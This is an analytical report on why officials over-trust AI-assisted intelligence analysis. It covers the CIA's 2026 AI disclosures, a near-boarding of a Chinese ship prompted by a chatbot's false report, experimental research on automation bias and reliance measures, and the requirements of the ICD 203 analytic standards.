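# Countermeasures against Unwarranted Deference to AI Intelligence Analysis

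## AI analysis in government and why it looks authoritative

Intelligence analysis turns information about foreign governments, armed groups and other threats into judgments that a government can use. Over the past several years, agencies such as the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) have started using large language models for this work. A large language model, or model for short, is an AI system that learns from very large amounts of text and then writes answers, summaries and analyses on request. Officials and commanders now receive assessments that a model helped to write, and they may give these unwarranted authority, meaning more weight than the model's reliability on that kind of question justifies. Intelligence officers and researchers have proposed several ways to reduce this, most of which change what the reader sees beside the analysis.

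### Analysts, readers and models

An analytic product is a written or spoken assessment that interprets information for a decision-maker, the official, commander or minister who acts on it. It might be a page in a president's morning briefing, a long study of a foreign army, or a few paragraphs to a naval command about a single ship. The analyst takes raw material, such as an intercepted phone call or a satellite photograph, and explains what it means, for instance that a foreign government will probably test a missile this month.

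*AI and Expertise*, written by a counterintelligence analyst under the pen name Martin, says that decision-makers delegate observation and interpretation to an intelligence service because a policymaker cannot sit in on another country's deliberations and a military planner cannot go and look at an enemy's missiles. Readers can therefore rarely check an intelligence product against the world, though they can check who wrote it, whether that office has been right before, and whether the writers appear to have followed the rules.

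Analysts argue a good deal before they produce an intelligence report. *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (Pfaff, 2026), a research note in the CIA's journal, describes how they look for patterns, form hypotheses, weigh rival interpretations, decide how confident to be, bring out dissent and work toward an agreed position. Official analytic standards govern how they source and word the result.

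Analysts can use a model at several stages, which differ in how much the model affects their judgment. Search affects it least, though it still influences which documents the analyst reads. SCSP's *AI+Intelligence Summit*, the host's account of a 2026 summit, reports that two recently retired CIA executives described AI that sorts incoming data and finds documents by meaning instead of by exact words. Summarising goes further, since every summary leaves something out. Fortune (2024) reported that in a 2019 operation named Sable Spear, three years before the release of ChatGPT, a contractor used generative AI to supply US agencies with evidence summaries for possible criminal cases. Drafting judgments and writing whole reports go further still.

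The line between helping an analyst and making the judgment is hard to maintain. Pfaff, an associate professor at the US government's National Intelligence University, argues that models already affect analysis before analysts reach a conclusion, by shaping how they frame a problem and which options they consider. An analyst who asks a model for five explanations of a troop movement and gets five plausible ones starts from that list and stops looking for a sixth.

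An AI model writes by repeatedly estimating which piece of text is likely to come next, given everything before it, and adding that piece. The pieces are syllables or smaller fragments of words (Clark, 2025, *The Dangers of Overreliance*). Developers train the system further to follow instructions, and many current systems also search databases and work through a problem at length before answering. These additions make the answers much better, but false sentences still look the same as true ones because the same process produces both.

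### The CIA's disclosures of April 2026

Most of what the public knows about AI in CIA analysis comes from one speech. Michael Ellis, the agency's deputy director, gave it on April 9, 2026, at a Washington event of the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a nonprofit concerned with technology and national security. Ellis said the CIA had run more than 300 AI projects in the previous year and had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* also reported that AI "coworkers" inside the agency's analytic platforms will help draft key judgments, edit for clarity and compare drafts against tradecraft standards. Ellis expects officers to manage teams of AI agents within a decade.

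Ellis said the AI coworkers "won't do the thinking" for analysts. But drafting key judgments, the main conclusions of a product, means choosing which conclusion comes first and how strongly to state it. Editing such a draft is a different job from writing one from scratch. Whether the drafting counts as doing the thinking probably depends on how much time the analyst has.

Accounts of the first AI-generated report disagree about how much humans were involved. Simple News Channel's *CIA is trusting AI to help analyze* (2026), a repost of Politico's story, says Ellis revealed an "autonomous" intelligence report, and Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) makes the stronger claim in its title. SCSP, which hosted the speech, called the same report "AI-assisted". The type of document is also uncertain. Legal Tech Monitor's *The Silent Revolution* (2026),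 a blog post by someone who attended, credits the report to the Directorate of Operations, the part of the CIA that runs human sources. That directorate mainly issues reports of what its sources have told it, so if the post is right, the AI-generated report may not have been an analytic product. The post is informal, and no other source confirms this detail. None of these accounts identifies the report's subject or readers, or explains what checks people made before it went out.

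The direction of AI adoption is clearer than its present state. Ellis told the same audience that humans would make the key decisions. *CIA will take 'smart risks' and 'course correct' as it adopts AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, argued for speed in the summer, saying, "We simply can't afford to wait for a risk-free approach to emerging tech." Wayne McCool, a retired CIA executive at the SCSP summit, had urged a more limited rule, under which analysts experiment broadly but keep unrefined output away from policymakers. At about that time, an unrefined output was reaching people in the military who could act on it.

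### The Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the US war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated across the American military stating that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program. Lillis and Cohen (2026) broke the story for CNN on September 18 in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, and other outlets' versions derive from theirs.

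The report came from an analyst at Special Operations Command, which oversees US special operations forces. According to Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026), the analyst had queried an AI chatbot using intelligence from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii about the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined open-source information with classified signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other electronic signals) and misidentified the cargo. It is unclear whether the tool was a commercial product or was built for the government by a contractor or agency.

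The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report. *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) relays CNN's observation that the familiar format apparently made the flawed analysis look like a conventional product. This second use deserves as much attention as the first because it removed the signs of where the finding came from. The analyst knew that the false statement came from a chatbot, but everyone further along saw an ordinary report.

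According to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, commanders treated the report as accurate and began preparing to intercept the vessel. Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) quotes a CNN story in which four people described plans for an interception. Two of them said that armed personnel were preparing to board, and one of those two, along with another source, said that military planes were already in the air. Just before the operation, officials examined the report more closely, discovered that the analyst had used AI to produce it, found the chatbot's mistake, and called the operation off. One source described the report as "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war".

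All of this rests on anonymous sources. The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN, and US Central Command, whose area includes the Middle East, did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship*, an Agence France-Presse story in The Straits Times (2026). CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying, so outsiders cannot tell how far off the chatbot's answer was. Neither Schuler nor The Maritime Executive explains what prompted officials to take the closer look, which may be the most important missing fact for anyone designing safeguards. An agency can fix a routine check that came late, but if officials looked closer only because one person happened to feel uneasy, they caught the error by luck.

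Human analysts can make this kind of mistake without AI. In 1993 the United States accused a Chinese container ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran, and an inspection in Saudi Arabia found none. AI reduces the work needed to turn a wrong guess into a finished report, and allows more people to do it. CNN's sources said comparable errors had happened before, and that the military has no standard joint guidelines for catching AI mistakes in target identification. The Pentagon's principles require its AI systems to be traceable, reliable and governable, but Schuler notes that organisations use different systems and safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying the systems' output.

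### Why machine output looks objective

Commanders' trust in a familiar format has a long history. In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), the historian of science Theodore Porter argues that modern officials rely heavily on quantification largely because their position is weak. Fixed rules and calculations protect an official whom outsiders distrust, because a decision that follows from a rule looks impersonal and is hard to call favouritism. The US Army Corps of Engineers, one of Porter's main cases, made its cost-benefit rules for dams and waterways stricter as powerful opponents challenged its projects. On this account, people trust procedure partly because it seems to take the person out of the decision. A model's output benefits from the same habit because it also comes from running a procedure on data, sometimes with a number attached. Fortune reported that Rhombus Power, the contractor in Sable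 Spear, later used generative AI to forecast the Russian invasion of Ukraine four months before it began, with a stated certainty of 80%. The invasion happened, but a single success reveals very little about whether 80% was the right figure. A reader would need the firm's other forecasts, including the ones that failed, to judge that.

*Objectivity* (2007), by Lorraine Daston and Peter Galison, traces a related ideal they call mechanical objectivity, the nineteenth-century ambition to let instruments record nature while scientists held back their own will and taste. Their opening example is the physicist Arthur Worthington, who for years drew the splashes of falling drops as neat, symmetrical figures. When he managed to photograph the splashes in the 1890s, they turned out to be irregular, and his drawings now seemed to show what he had wanted to see. The camera earned its reputation for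 objectivity in cases like this one. But a camera registers light from the object in front of it, while a model's statement about a ship's cargo is an inference from text. The statement is much closer to Worthington's drawings than to his photographs, and readers who trust it as they would a photograph misunderstand what it is. Daston and Galison also describe how twentieth-century scientists came to accept that even mechanical images need expert interpretation, which they call trained judgment and which has always made up most of intelligence analysis.

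A machine also appears to have no motives, such as ambition for promotion or loyalty to a party. The communication researcher S. Shyam Sundar used the term "machine heuristic" for the resulting rule of thumb that anything a machine does must be free of bias. This idea especially appeals to people who suspect human analysts of bias. On February 20, 2026, Ratcliffe ordered the retraction or substantive revision of 19 CIA products for failing tradecraft standards and lacking independence from politics, as CIA (2026) announced. Ellis, who led the internal review behind that order, gave the speech about AI coworkers seven weeks later. Ellis did not present AI as a cure for bias, and the timing should not be taken to imply it. Still, a decision-maker who believes that analysts lean one way has an obvious reason to welcome analysis from a machine that appears to have no career or political interests.

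But this inference is weak. A model can carry slants from the text it learned from, its developer's later training and the wording of the user's question. Some officials already don't presume that every model is neutral. Politico's story notes that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has called the AI company Anthropic "woke". A model can also be wrong without having a motive, as in the ship case, where the chatbot had nothing to gain from a confrontation with China but still gave a wrong answer.

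Pfaff observes that AI-generated assessments sound authoritative, with coherent explanations, confident language and orderly arguments, and that analysts may give them too much weight as a result. When only people wrote reports, clear and well-organised writing was some evidence of care, since it usually took someone who had worked through the material. A model can easily produce equally polished prose whether or not the evidence is any good, so polish is now much weaker evidence of care. Pfaff also claims that AI cannot think, which is much more contestable, but the point about prose doesn't depend on it, because a system that reasoned superbly would still write its occasional mistakes in the same assured tone. Workplaces can add to the effect. In *Judgment Under Tempo*, Edmondson, a senior analyst at the US Office of Naval Intelligence, argues that digital platforms which reward speed and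 legibility gradually make deeper understanding and restraint harder to sustain.

Finally, readers of a finished AI analysis can't see the choices people made in producing it. Someone chose the model and decided which databases it could search. An analyst worded the question, perhaps reworded it after a dull first answer, kept some paragraphs and cut others. Any of these choices can change the conclusion. Human analysis has a similar problem. The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle* notes that the alternative hypotheses and source biases an analyst weighed "do not travel with the document". However, a decision-maker can call a human author and ask about them. A model will also give an explanation on request, but that explanation is newly written text and may not match how the earlier answer was produced.

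This report covers four proposals for reducing unwarranted deference to AI analysis. Statements of likelihood and confidence give the reader the probability that a judgment is true and, separately, an account of how solid the evidence and reasoning behind it are. A model panel puts the same question to several models and shows their answers side by side, so the reader can see where they disagree. An AI red team is a separate AI system assigned to build the best case against an analysis. An audit trail records the sources, prompts, model versions and human edits that led to a product, so a reviewer can trace a claim back to its origin. The last three closely resemble Pfaff's recommendations to use several models together, require devil's advocacy and log AI's contribution.

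## When deference to an AI analysis is unwarranted

Deference to an AI analysis is unwarranted when decision-makers give it more weight than its reliability supports. Weight is how far the analysis moves their judgment or action, and reliability is how often the source has been right on similar questions. A single outcome doesn't settle whether deference was warranted. A tool that mostly guesses will sometimes be right, and a commander who acts on one of its correct reports has been lucky. Acting on a report from a source with an excellent record may be reasonable even if the report turns out to be wrong.

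Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 ships on a route carry weapons parts, and that a model flags 90% of those ships but also 10% of the others. For every 1,000 ships, it will flag 9 that carry weapons parts and 99 that don't. A flag therefore raises the probability that a ship is carrying weapons parts from 1% to about 8%, which is a good reason to look closer. A commander who hears that the model is "90% accurate" and concludes that a flagged ship is 90% likely to carry them has overestimated the probability about elevenfold.

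Deference also requires evidence that the model is reliable on the kind of question being asked. A model that translates intercepted messages almost perfectly may be poor at inferring a ship's cargo from its manifest. Often nobody has measured the model's accuracy on the exact kind of question a minister is asking. The reader then has to rely on the model's record at the most similar task and on whatever evidence the analysis cites, which may justify giving it some weight but rarely a great deal.

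### Trust, automation bias and justified deference

Trust is a feeling about a source, and people can trust a source without following it. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) define reliance as observable behaviour. They give the example of a bank customer who distrusts the adviser but decides that the advice is still the best option. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023) argue in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance, because time pressure, perceived risk and self-confidence also affect what people do. For example, a minister with ten minutes before a meeting may use an AI analysis despite distrusting it.

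In the experiment reported in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's ratings of how much they relied on an AI system had a moderate correlation of 0.425 with how often they followed its advice, accounting for about 18% of the variation. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and concluded that ratings of trust and confidence do not show whether people rely on AI appropriately. If officials say they trust AI less after a training course, that is weak evidence about whether they would act on a false report.

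Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it, is one cause of unwarranted authority. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes two forms: errors of commission, in which a person follows a wrong instruction, and errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine raised no alarm. An organisation's rules can also give an analysis too much authority. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) points out that standard procedures could require military personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, in which case the fault lies with whoever wrote the procedures. Neither cause seems to explain the authority of the report on the Chinese ship. Most of its readers apparently did not know that a chatbot had produced the finding, so they can't have believed it out of a habit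 of trusting machines.

Heavy deference can also be correct. Schemmer and colleagues cite an earlier example in which an automated system is right 99% of the time and a person 50%, so the person does best by always following the system. They add that if the system's errors are random, nobody can spot them, and it makes sense to follow whichever of the two performs better on average. Judging case by case helps only when some of the errors follow a pattern that a person can learn to recognise.

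Rejecting a system's correct output can also kill people. In 1988 the US Navy cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people aboard. According to Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

### Measuring reliance in both directions

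A useful measure has to count over-reliance, which means accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance, which means rejecting right advice. Most experiments do this by asking each question twice. The participant answers alone, sees the AI's advice, and then gives a final answer. Schemmer and colleagues use the cases where the first answer and the advice disagree to calculate two rates, which *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) writes out as ratios:

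- **Relative AI reliance** is the number of wrong first answers that people changed to match correct advice, divided by all the wrong first answers that met correct advice.
- **Relative self-reliance** is the number of correct first answers that people kept against wrong advice, divided by all the correct first answers that met wrong advice.

Cases where the person and the AI agree are excluded, because the final answer then doesn't show whether the person relied on the AI or on their own judgment.

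The table below shows how an imaginary analyst would do on 100 yes-or-no questions. The analyst's first answer is right 60 times, the model is right 80 times, and their errors are independent. The last three columns give the number of correct final answers with no remedy, after a general warning that AI makes mistakes, and after a check that helps the analyst recognise when the model's advice is wrong.

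| First answer | AI advice | Cases | Correct, no remedy | Correct, general warning | Correct, targeted check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 48 | 48 | 48 | 48 |
| Wrong | Right | 32 | 24 | 16 | 24 |
| Right | Wrong | 12 | 6 | 9 | 9 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total correct** | | **100** | **78** | **73** | **81** |
| Relative AI reliance | | | 75% | 50% | 75% |
| Relative self-reliance | | | 50% | 75% | 75% |

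The general warning raises relative self-reliance from 50% to 75%, as intended, and the analyst abandons only 3 correct answers for wrong advice instead of 6. But relative AI reliance falls by the same 25 points, and because the model is usually right, that fall affects many more cases. The analyst now rejects 16 pieces of correct advice instead of 8, and accuracy drops from 78% to 73%. The targeted check prevents the same 3 errors without adding any, which makes the analyst slightly more accurate than the model alone.

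Suppose a model is right on 80% of yes-or-no questions and an analyst working alone is right on 60%. The disagreements in which the model is right then outnumber those in which the analyst is right by exactly the gap in their accuracy, or 20 in every 100 questions. If a warning makes the analyst follow advice 25 percentage points less often, whether the advice is right or wrong, the analyst loses 5 correct answers in every 100. In general, accuracy changes by *d* × (*H* − *A*), where *d* is the drop in how often the analyst follows advice, *H* is the analyst's unaided accuracy and *A* is the model's accuracy. If the model were right only 40% of the time and the analyst still 60%, the same warning would gain 5 correct answers in every 100. A remedy that makes people uniformly warier therefore helps only on questions where they are more accurate on their own than the model is.

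People who cannot tell right advice from wrong become more accurate on average if they follow a good model more often, as Schoeffer and colleagues showed in *On the Interdependence of Reliance Behavior and Accuracy*. An experimenter who looks only at accuracy could mistake this for better judgment. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding written explanations to AI advice raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But the explanations did not help participants tell right advice from wrong. Participants overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7% of the time) as without them (40.0%).

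Teams of people and AI often do worse than the AI alone, which suggests that the people rely on it too little, but researchers who look at individual decisions find that most of the damage comes from accepting wrong advice. To explain this conflict, *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compares each person with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information. It splits the person's shortfall into the loss from following advice too often or too seldom and the loss from following it on the wrong occasions.

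The same division applies to the table if the evidence would let an ideal analyst spot every error. That analyst would follow the model in 32 of the 44 disagreements and get 92 answers right. With no remedy, the imaginary analyst follows it in 30 and gets 78 right. An ideal analyst limited to following it in 30 would still get 90 right. So 2 of the 14 lost answers come from how often the imaginary analyst relies on the model, and 12 come from choosing badly when to rely on it. A remedy for this analyst should mostly help the analyst choose when to rely on the model.

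Counting every error equally can be a bad simplification in intelligence work. Boarding a foreign ship because of a false report may do far more harm than missing one shipment. The general warning prevented 3 errors of over-reliance and added 8 of under-reliance, so it would still be worthwhile if each error of over-reliance did more than about 2.7 times as much harm as one of under-reliance. An agency might reasonably use the warning for reports that could lead to the use of force but not for routine summaries.

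### How good the advice is by late 2026

A general warning against deferring to AI does more harm as models become more capable. By late 2026 the strongest models do expert-level work in mathematics, software and parts of science, and they answer many well-defined questions correctly more often than a competent person working alone. Much weaker models could already outperform people on some tasks. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) matched 23 experienced quiz players with AI teammates built on older systems such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The human teams' first guesses were right 42.8% of the time, compared with 59.4% for a randomly chosen AI teammate.

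There is much less public evidence of how well models answer the questions that intelligence agencies ask, many of which concern things somebody is trying to hide. A model that is excellent at summarising a hundred cables may be mediocre at judging whether a general is bluffing. Agencies need a separate score for each task, because an average would lead them to rely on the model too much for some tasks and too little for others.

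Better models may also make the remaining errors harder to catch. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin cite a 2016 review which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors when the assistance was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Someone who has checked fifty correct answers in a row has little reason to expect the fifty-first to be wrong. The total number of mistakes can still fall as models improve, but a larger share of them may reach the decision-maker.

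### Two experiments with aircraft

Most research on reliance is not about national security. To try to fill that gap, Horowitz and Kahn (*Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, 2023; published in *International Studies Quarterly*, 2024) studied about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries: Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. The samples were nationally representative, except in Russia and China, where they represented urban adults.

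Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's, using features such as wing and tail shape. After five practice rounds with feedback, they played ten timed rounds, five easier and five harder. They had 10 or 7 seconds to look at each image, and some features were partly or wholly hidden. In most rounds they then received a recommendation from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was described as having undergone "extensive testing and training" or as still in testing, and whether its recommendation was correct. In a control condition, participants received no advice.

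People who knew a little about AI were the most likely to switch their answers after AI advice. The predicted chance of switching was 20% among people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% in the middle of the range, and 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate what they know. Confidence in the task also mattered. People who had failed every practice round switched more than 25% of the time after AI advice, compared with 18% for those with perfect practice scores.

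Horowitz and Kahn define automation bias as relying on an algorithm more than its reliability justifies, but they mainly measured how often people switched their answers, regardless of whether the advice was right. A fall in switching from 25% to 16% could mean that knowledgeable people resisted bad advice, ignored good advice, or both. An appendix provides limited further evidence that, among people with low confidence in their own ability, those with more AI background made better use of the advice, with accuracy rising from about 50% to nearly 70%.

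Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin ran the same experiment in May 2025 with cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They emailed 529 students on a compulsory international relations course, offered a small amount of course credit, and received 236 completed surveys. They compared the cadets with members of the public from the nine-country data, which Horowitz and Kahn had collected in 2022. Cadets are young and all attend university, so the comparison included only the 702 of some 9,000 people who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Because those 702 people were also participants in the first experiment, the two papers do not provide independent evidence about the public.

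Cadets followed wrong AI advice less often than the public. Across the easier rounds, they switched to a wrong recommendation in 3.9% of cases, against 9.0% for the public. In only the rounds with wrong AI advice, the predicted rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjusting for practice scores, AI background, attitudes to AI, age and sex. Cadets' general trust in AI was slightly higher than the public's (0.61 against 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1), so lower trust can't explain the difference.

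The evidence on under-reliance is much weaker. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets failed to follow correct advice in 44.4% of cases and the public in 45.1%, and conclude that the cadets' training had not reduced their reluctance to accept good advice. But these percentages are based on 516 cases for cadets and 1,592 for the public, about as many as one would expect if they included every easier round with AI advice. Many participants in those rounds would already have had the right answer and had no reason to switch. The percentages therefore aren't rates of under-reliance, and can't be used to calculate relative AI reliance or relative self-reliance without the underlying data.

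It is also unclear why the cadets did better. Their practice score was 77%, against the public's 52%, which is close to chance on a question with two possible answers. Someone who is practically guessing has good reason to follow an adviser described as well tested, so some of what the paper counts as automation bias may have been reasonable deference. Adjusting for practice scores and AI background left most of the gap in place, and neither factor had a significant effect of its own. The remaining gap could reflect military training, the selection of people who get into West Point, the three years between the surveys or the difference in nationality. The paper acknowledges that it cannot prove training was the cause. Horowitz, quoted in Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026), calls the cadets' training "probably not representative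 of the average military right now".

Cadets paid more attention than the public to how well tested the adviser was supposed to be. They switched 8.5% of the time when the adviser was described as extensively tested and 4.6% when it was described as still in testing, while the public's rates were almost identical at 11.7% and 11.4%. (The paper's summary tables give overall switching rates about twice as high, so the contrast is safer to use than the levels.) Considering how well an adviser has been tested is a good habit if the descriptions are accurate. But the researchers assigned correct and incorrect advice at random, so an adviser described as extensively tested was no more likely to be right. The cadets' habit could lead them to defer to an unreliable analysis if it came with an impressive description.

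### From survey participants to ministers and commanders

The main strength of a survey experiment is that random assignment isolates the effect of one change, such as a different description of the adviser. It can show that one way of presenting advice leads to fewer errors than another among comparable people. The error rates are unlikely to carry over to cabinet decisions. Participants had seconds to look at a picture, faced no consequences for errors, and could check the advice against the picture in the easier rounds. A minister reading that a foreign government is about to test a missile usually has no picture to check and may not learn for months whether the judgment was right.

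Horowitz and Kahn defend using the general public partly by arguing that relatively junior personnel, not White House officials, identify aircraft. This fairly supports applying the results to radar operators, but gives little support for applying them to ministers. The wider literature has the same limitation, since 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used lay people or online workers.

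The quiz players in Gor and colleagues' study came closer to real expertise. They worked in teams, in a competition they cared about, and their final answers were right in 81.7% of 1,440 decisions. They failed to take correct AI advice in 3.9% of the cases where it would have helped, and gave up a correct answer for a wrong one in only 1.7%. Their share of wrong answers fell from 28% to 18% during the tournament. But a quiz team learns the right answer almost at once and can adjust its opinion of each AI teammate, while senior officials seldom get feedback that fast.

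Experiments that ask for a first answer before showing the AI's advice may not match how decisions are made. Schoeffer and colleagues note that many real decisions include no separate human judgment before the AI's recommendation arrives, and that people who have committed to an answer may stick to it. These experiments could therefore understate how much a briefing will sway a minister who opens it with no view. Both rates also exclude cases of agreement, so they don't cover a minister who already holds the briefing's conclusion. The West Point experiment also could not measure errors of omission, although an analysis that never mentions a threat may mislead a government as badly as one that invents it.

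### A test for remedies

The first part of the test is whether a remedy reduces over-reliance more than it raises under-reliance. Researchers need to compare numbers of errors, because equal changes in the two rates can produce very different numbers, as the general warning showed. They also need a realistic mix of questions and an estimate of how much harm each kind of error does. Results so far give no reason to assume that a remedy will succeed. Raees and Papangelis list seven studies in which an intervention improved appropriate reliance, five in which it had a negative effect and six in which it had no explicit effect, though they use "intervention" loosely and include making the task harder.

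The second part is whether the remedy still works once the analysis has passed from analyst to decision-maker. In the experiments described here, the person who saw the advice also made the decision. In an agency, an analyst may query the model, an editor may shorten the draft, and a briefer may reduce it to two spoken sentences. In the ship case, the finding's origin was already missing after the first of these steps.

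A remedy can help the decision-maker if they see and understand it, or if it changed the judgment before the analyst sent the product. A warning that appears only on the analyst's screen and leads to no change in the text meets neither condition.

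## What existing analytic standards require and how well they work

US intelligence agencies already have rules meant to keep analysts from overstating what they know. Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203) sets out how analysts should describe their evidence, express doubt and weigh other explanations, and the agencies grade samples of their work against it. The directive was written with human analysts in mind and does not mention AI. It still matters for AI analysis because officials adopting one of the remedies would probably write it into this directive. Nearly twenty years of experience with ICD 203 also give some idea of what written standards can achieve.

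### The Iraq estimate and the 2004 law

A National Intelligence Estimate is the most formal kind of joint assessment that US intelligence agencies write. In October 2002 they issued one on Iraq's weapons, judging that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. The United States invaded in March 2003, and its inspectors found no stockpiles and no active nuclear programme.

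Much of the evidence was weaker than it looked. The claim that Iraq had mobile laboratories for biological weapons came mainly from a defector code-named Curveball, who had invented it. The nuclear judgment relied heavily on Iraq's attempts to buy aluminium tubes, which CIA analysts thought were for enriching uranium, though Department of Energy specialists disagreed. Both claims reached the public while the dissents stayed classified, as the former CIA analyst Julia Curlee notes in *What They Want to Hear* (2026). In July 2004 the Senate Intelligence Committee also criticised "layering", in which analysts built new judgments on older ones without carrying the older doubts forward. A model that summarises past assessments can make the same mistake across far more documents.

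Congress was by then also responding to the attacks of September 11, 2001, which the 9/11 Commission blamed partly on agencies' failure to share what they knew. In December 2004 President George W. Bush signed the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act, which created a Director of National Intelligence to lead the agencies. According to the director's office (ODNI), the law requires that someone be responsible for ensuring that finished products are "timely, objective, independent of political considerations", based on all available sources and consistent with proper tradecraft, meaning analysts' methods. Riehle (2025), a US counterintelligence analyst for three decades, writes in *How do we know if an intelligence analytic product is good* that the CIA already had a product evaluation staff in the 1980s. The 2004 law extended the practice of evaluating analysis to every agency.

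The first ICD 203 dates from June 21, 2007. The version in force is ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), which then-director James Clapper signed on January 2, 2015. It has been amended twice, but neither amendment changed the standards themselves. One made ODNI's analytic ombuds, who hears analysts' complaints about bias and political pressure, the head of a network of such officials across the agencies. The published copy appears to date this amendment to January 21, 2022, which can't be right because the amendment cites a memorandum from August 2022. The other amendment requires agencies to train analysts in the standards every year. It has no date on the published copy but may date from June 2023, when the director approved the standards again. In April 2026, ODNI's official list, *Intelligence Community Directives*, still included ICD 203, under a notice that all such policies were being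 reviewed "for compliance with Executive direction".

### What analysts have to do

The directive contains five standards, and the first four follow the 2004 law closely. Analysis must be objective, independent of political considerations, timely, and based on all available sources. The fifth standard is that it must follow nine tradecraft standards:

1. Describe the sources, data and methods behind a judgment, and how far a reader can trust them. An analyst who learned about a ship's cargo from a chatbot would explain that, and what material the chatbot had used.
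2. Explain how uncertain the main judgments are, using a fixed scale of words for likelihood and keeping confidence separate from it.
3. Separate information from assumptions and judgments. "The manifest lists steel pipe" is information, while "the pipe is for a weapons programme" is a judgment, and a model's summary can easily merge them into one statement.
4. Weigh alternative explanations. A report on that ship would consider whether the pipe was for an oil refinery, and name the evidence that would point one way or the other.
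5. Address what matters to the reader and what the analysis implies.
6. Put a clear main message first and support it with sound reasoning, including significant evidence against it.
7. Explain whether a judgment is new, unchanged or different from earlier ones, and tell readers about significant disagreements between agencies.
8. Make the most accurate judgments possible, without avoiding hard ones for fear of being wrong.
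9. Use maps, charts and other visual material where it helps.

Most of the nine standards describe what products "should" do. The few strict rules cover the words for likelihood and how analysts may combine them with levels of confidence, which are among the easiest things to check. Agencies may also adapt the standards to a product's purpose, sources, deadline and readers. This is sensible, since a warning about an attack that evening can't include a long discussion of alternatives. But it also means that the standards require the least of urgent reports, which commanders may act on within hours.

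The first tradecraft standard arguably covers AI already, because a model that helped produce a judgment is part of the method. But an analyst could also take "methodologies" to mean things like statistical techniques, and treat a chatbot as an office tool that, like a spell-checker, doesn't need to be mentioned. Neither reading is obviously wrong. A companion directive, ICD 206, governs how analysts describe their sources.

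It is also unclear whether ICD 203 applied to the report on the Chinese ship. The directive binds the 18 organisations in the US intelligence community, along with any others added by the president, or jointly by the director and a department head. The analyst worked for Special Operations Command, which isn't one of the 18. If the directive did apply, an ordinary-looking report that didn't mention the chatbot would have been hard to reconcile with the first tradecraft standard. If it didn't, changing ICD 203 alone would not cover every analyst whose work can lead to the use of force.

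### Grading, training and the ombuds

Each year an ODNI group called Analytic Integrity and Standards grades a random sample of products from across the agencies and reports its findings to Congress. Riehle writes that two graders separately score a product on each standard from 0 (poor) to 3 (excellent), then discuss their scores until they agree, and a third person reviews the result. The document that defines the scores does not appear to be public, according to van Gelder's *The ODNI Rating Scale Issues Abound* (2019).

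Agencies run their own evaluations. At the Defense Intelligence Agency, a board randomly selects products every six months and gives each to two analysts from a different division, who score it and explain each score in writing. The board reports only combined results, so managers can use them to decide what to teach without singling out individual analysts. These programmes depend on someone caring about them. When Riehle took charge of counterintelligence analysis at the Defense Department in 2011, the existing evaluations "provided little usable data". He revived them using the Defense Intelligence Agency's process, but the new programme did not last long after he left.

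All of this grading happens after publication. If the ship report had fallen into a grading sample, graders might have found the fault months after the boarding. ICD 203 makes the head of each agency responsible for ensuring that products meet the standards, but it does not specify what checks a draft must pass before release. An agency could learn from grading that its analysts often fail to mention the AI model they used, but grading could not protect the reader of any particular report.

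The ombuds handles complaints about problems that grades might miss. Analysts can go to this official in confidence about bias, political pressure or poor tradecraft, and the ombuds can advise them, arbitrate or open an inquiry. Analysts outside ODNI must first use their own agency's procedures, unless they believe those won't keep their names private. The process works only if someone notices a problem and is willing to object. When a model drafts a product and one person edits it, fewer people know the material well enough to notice a problem.

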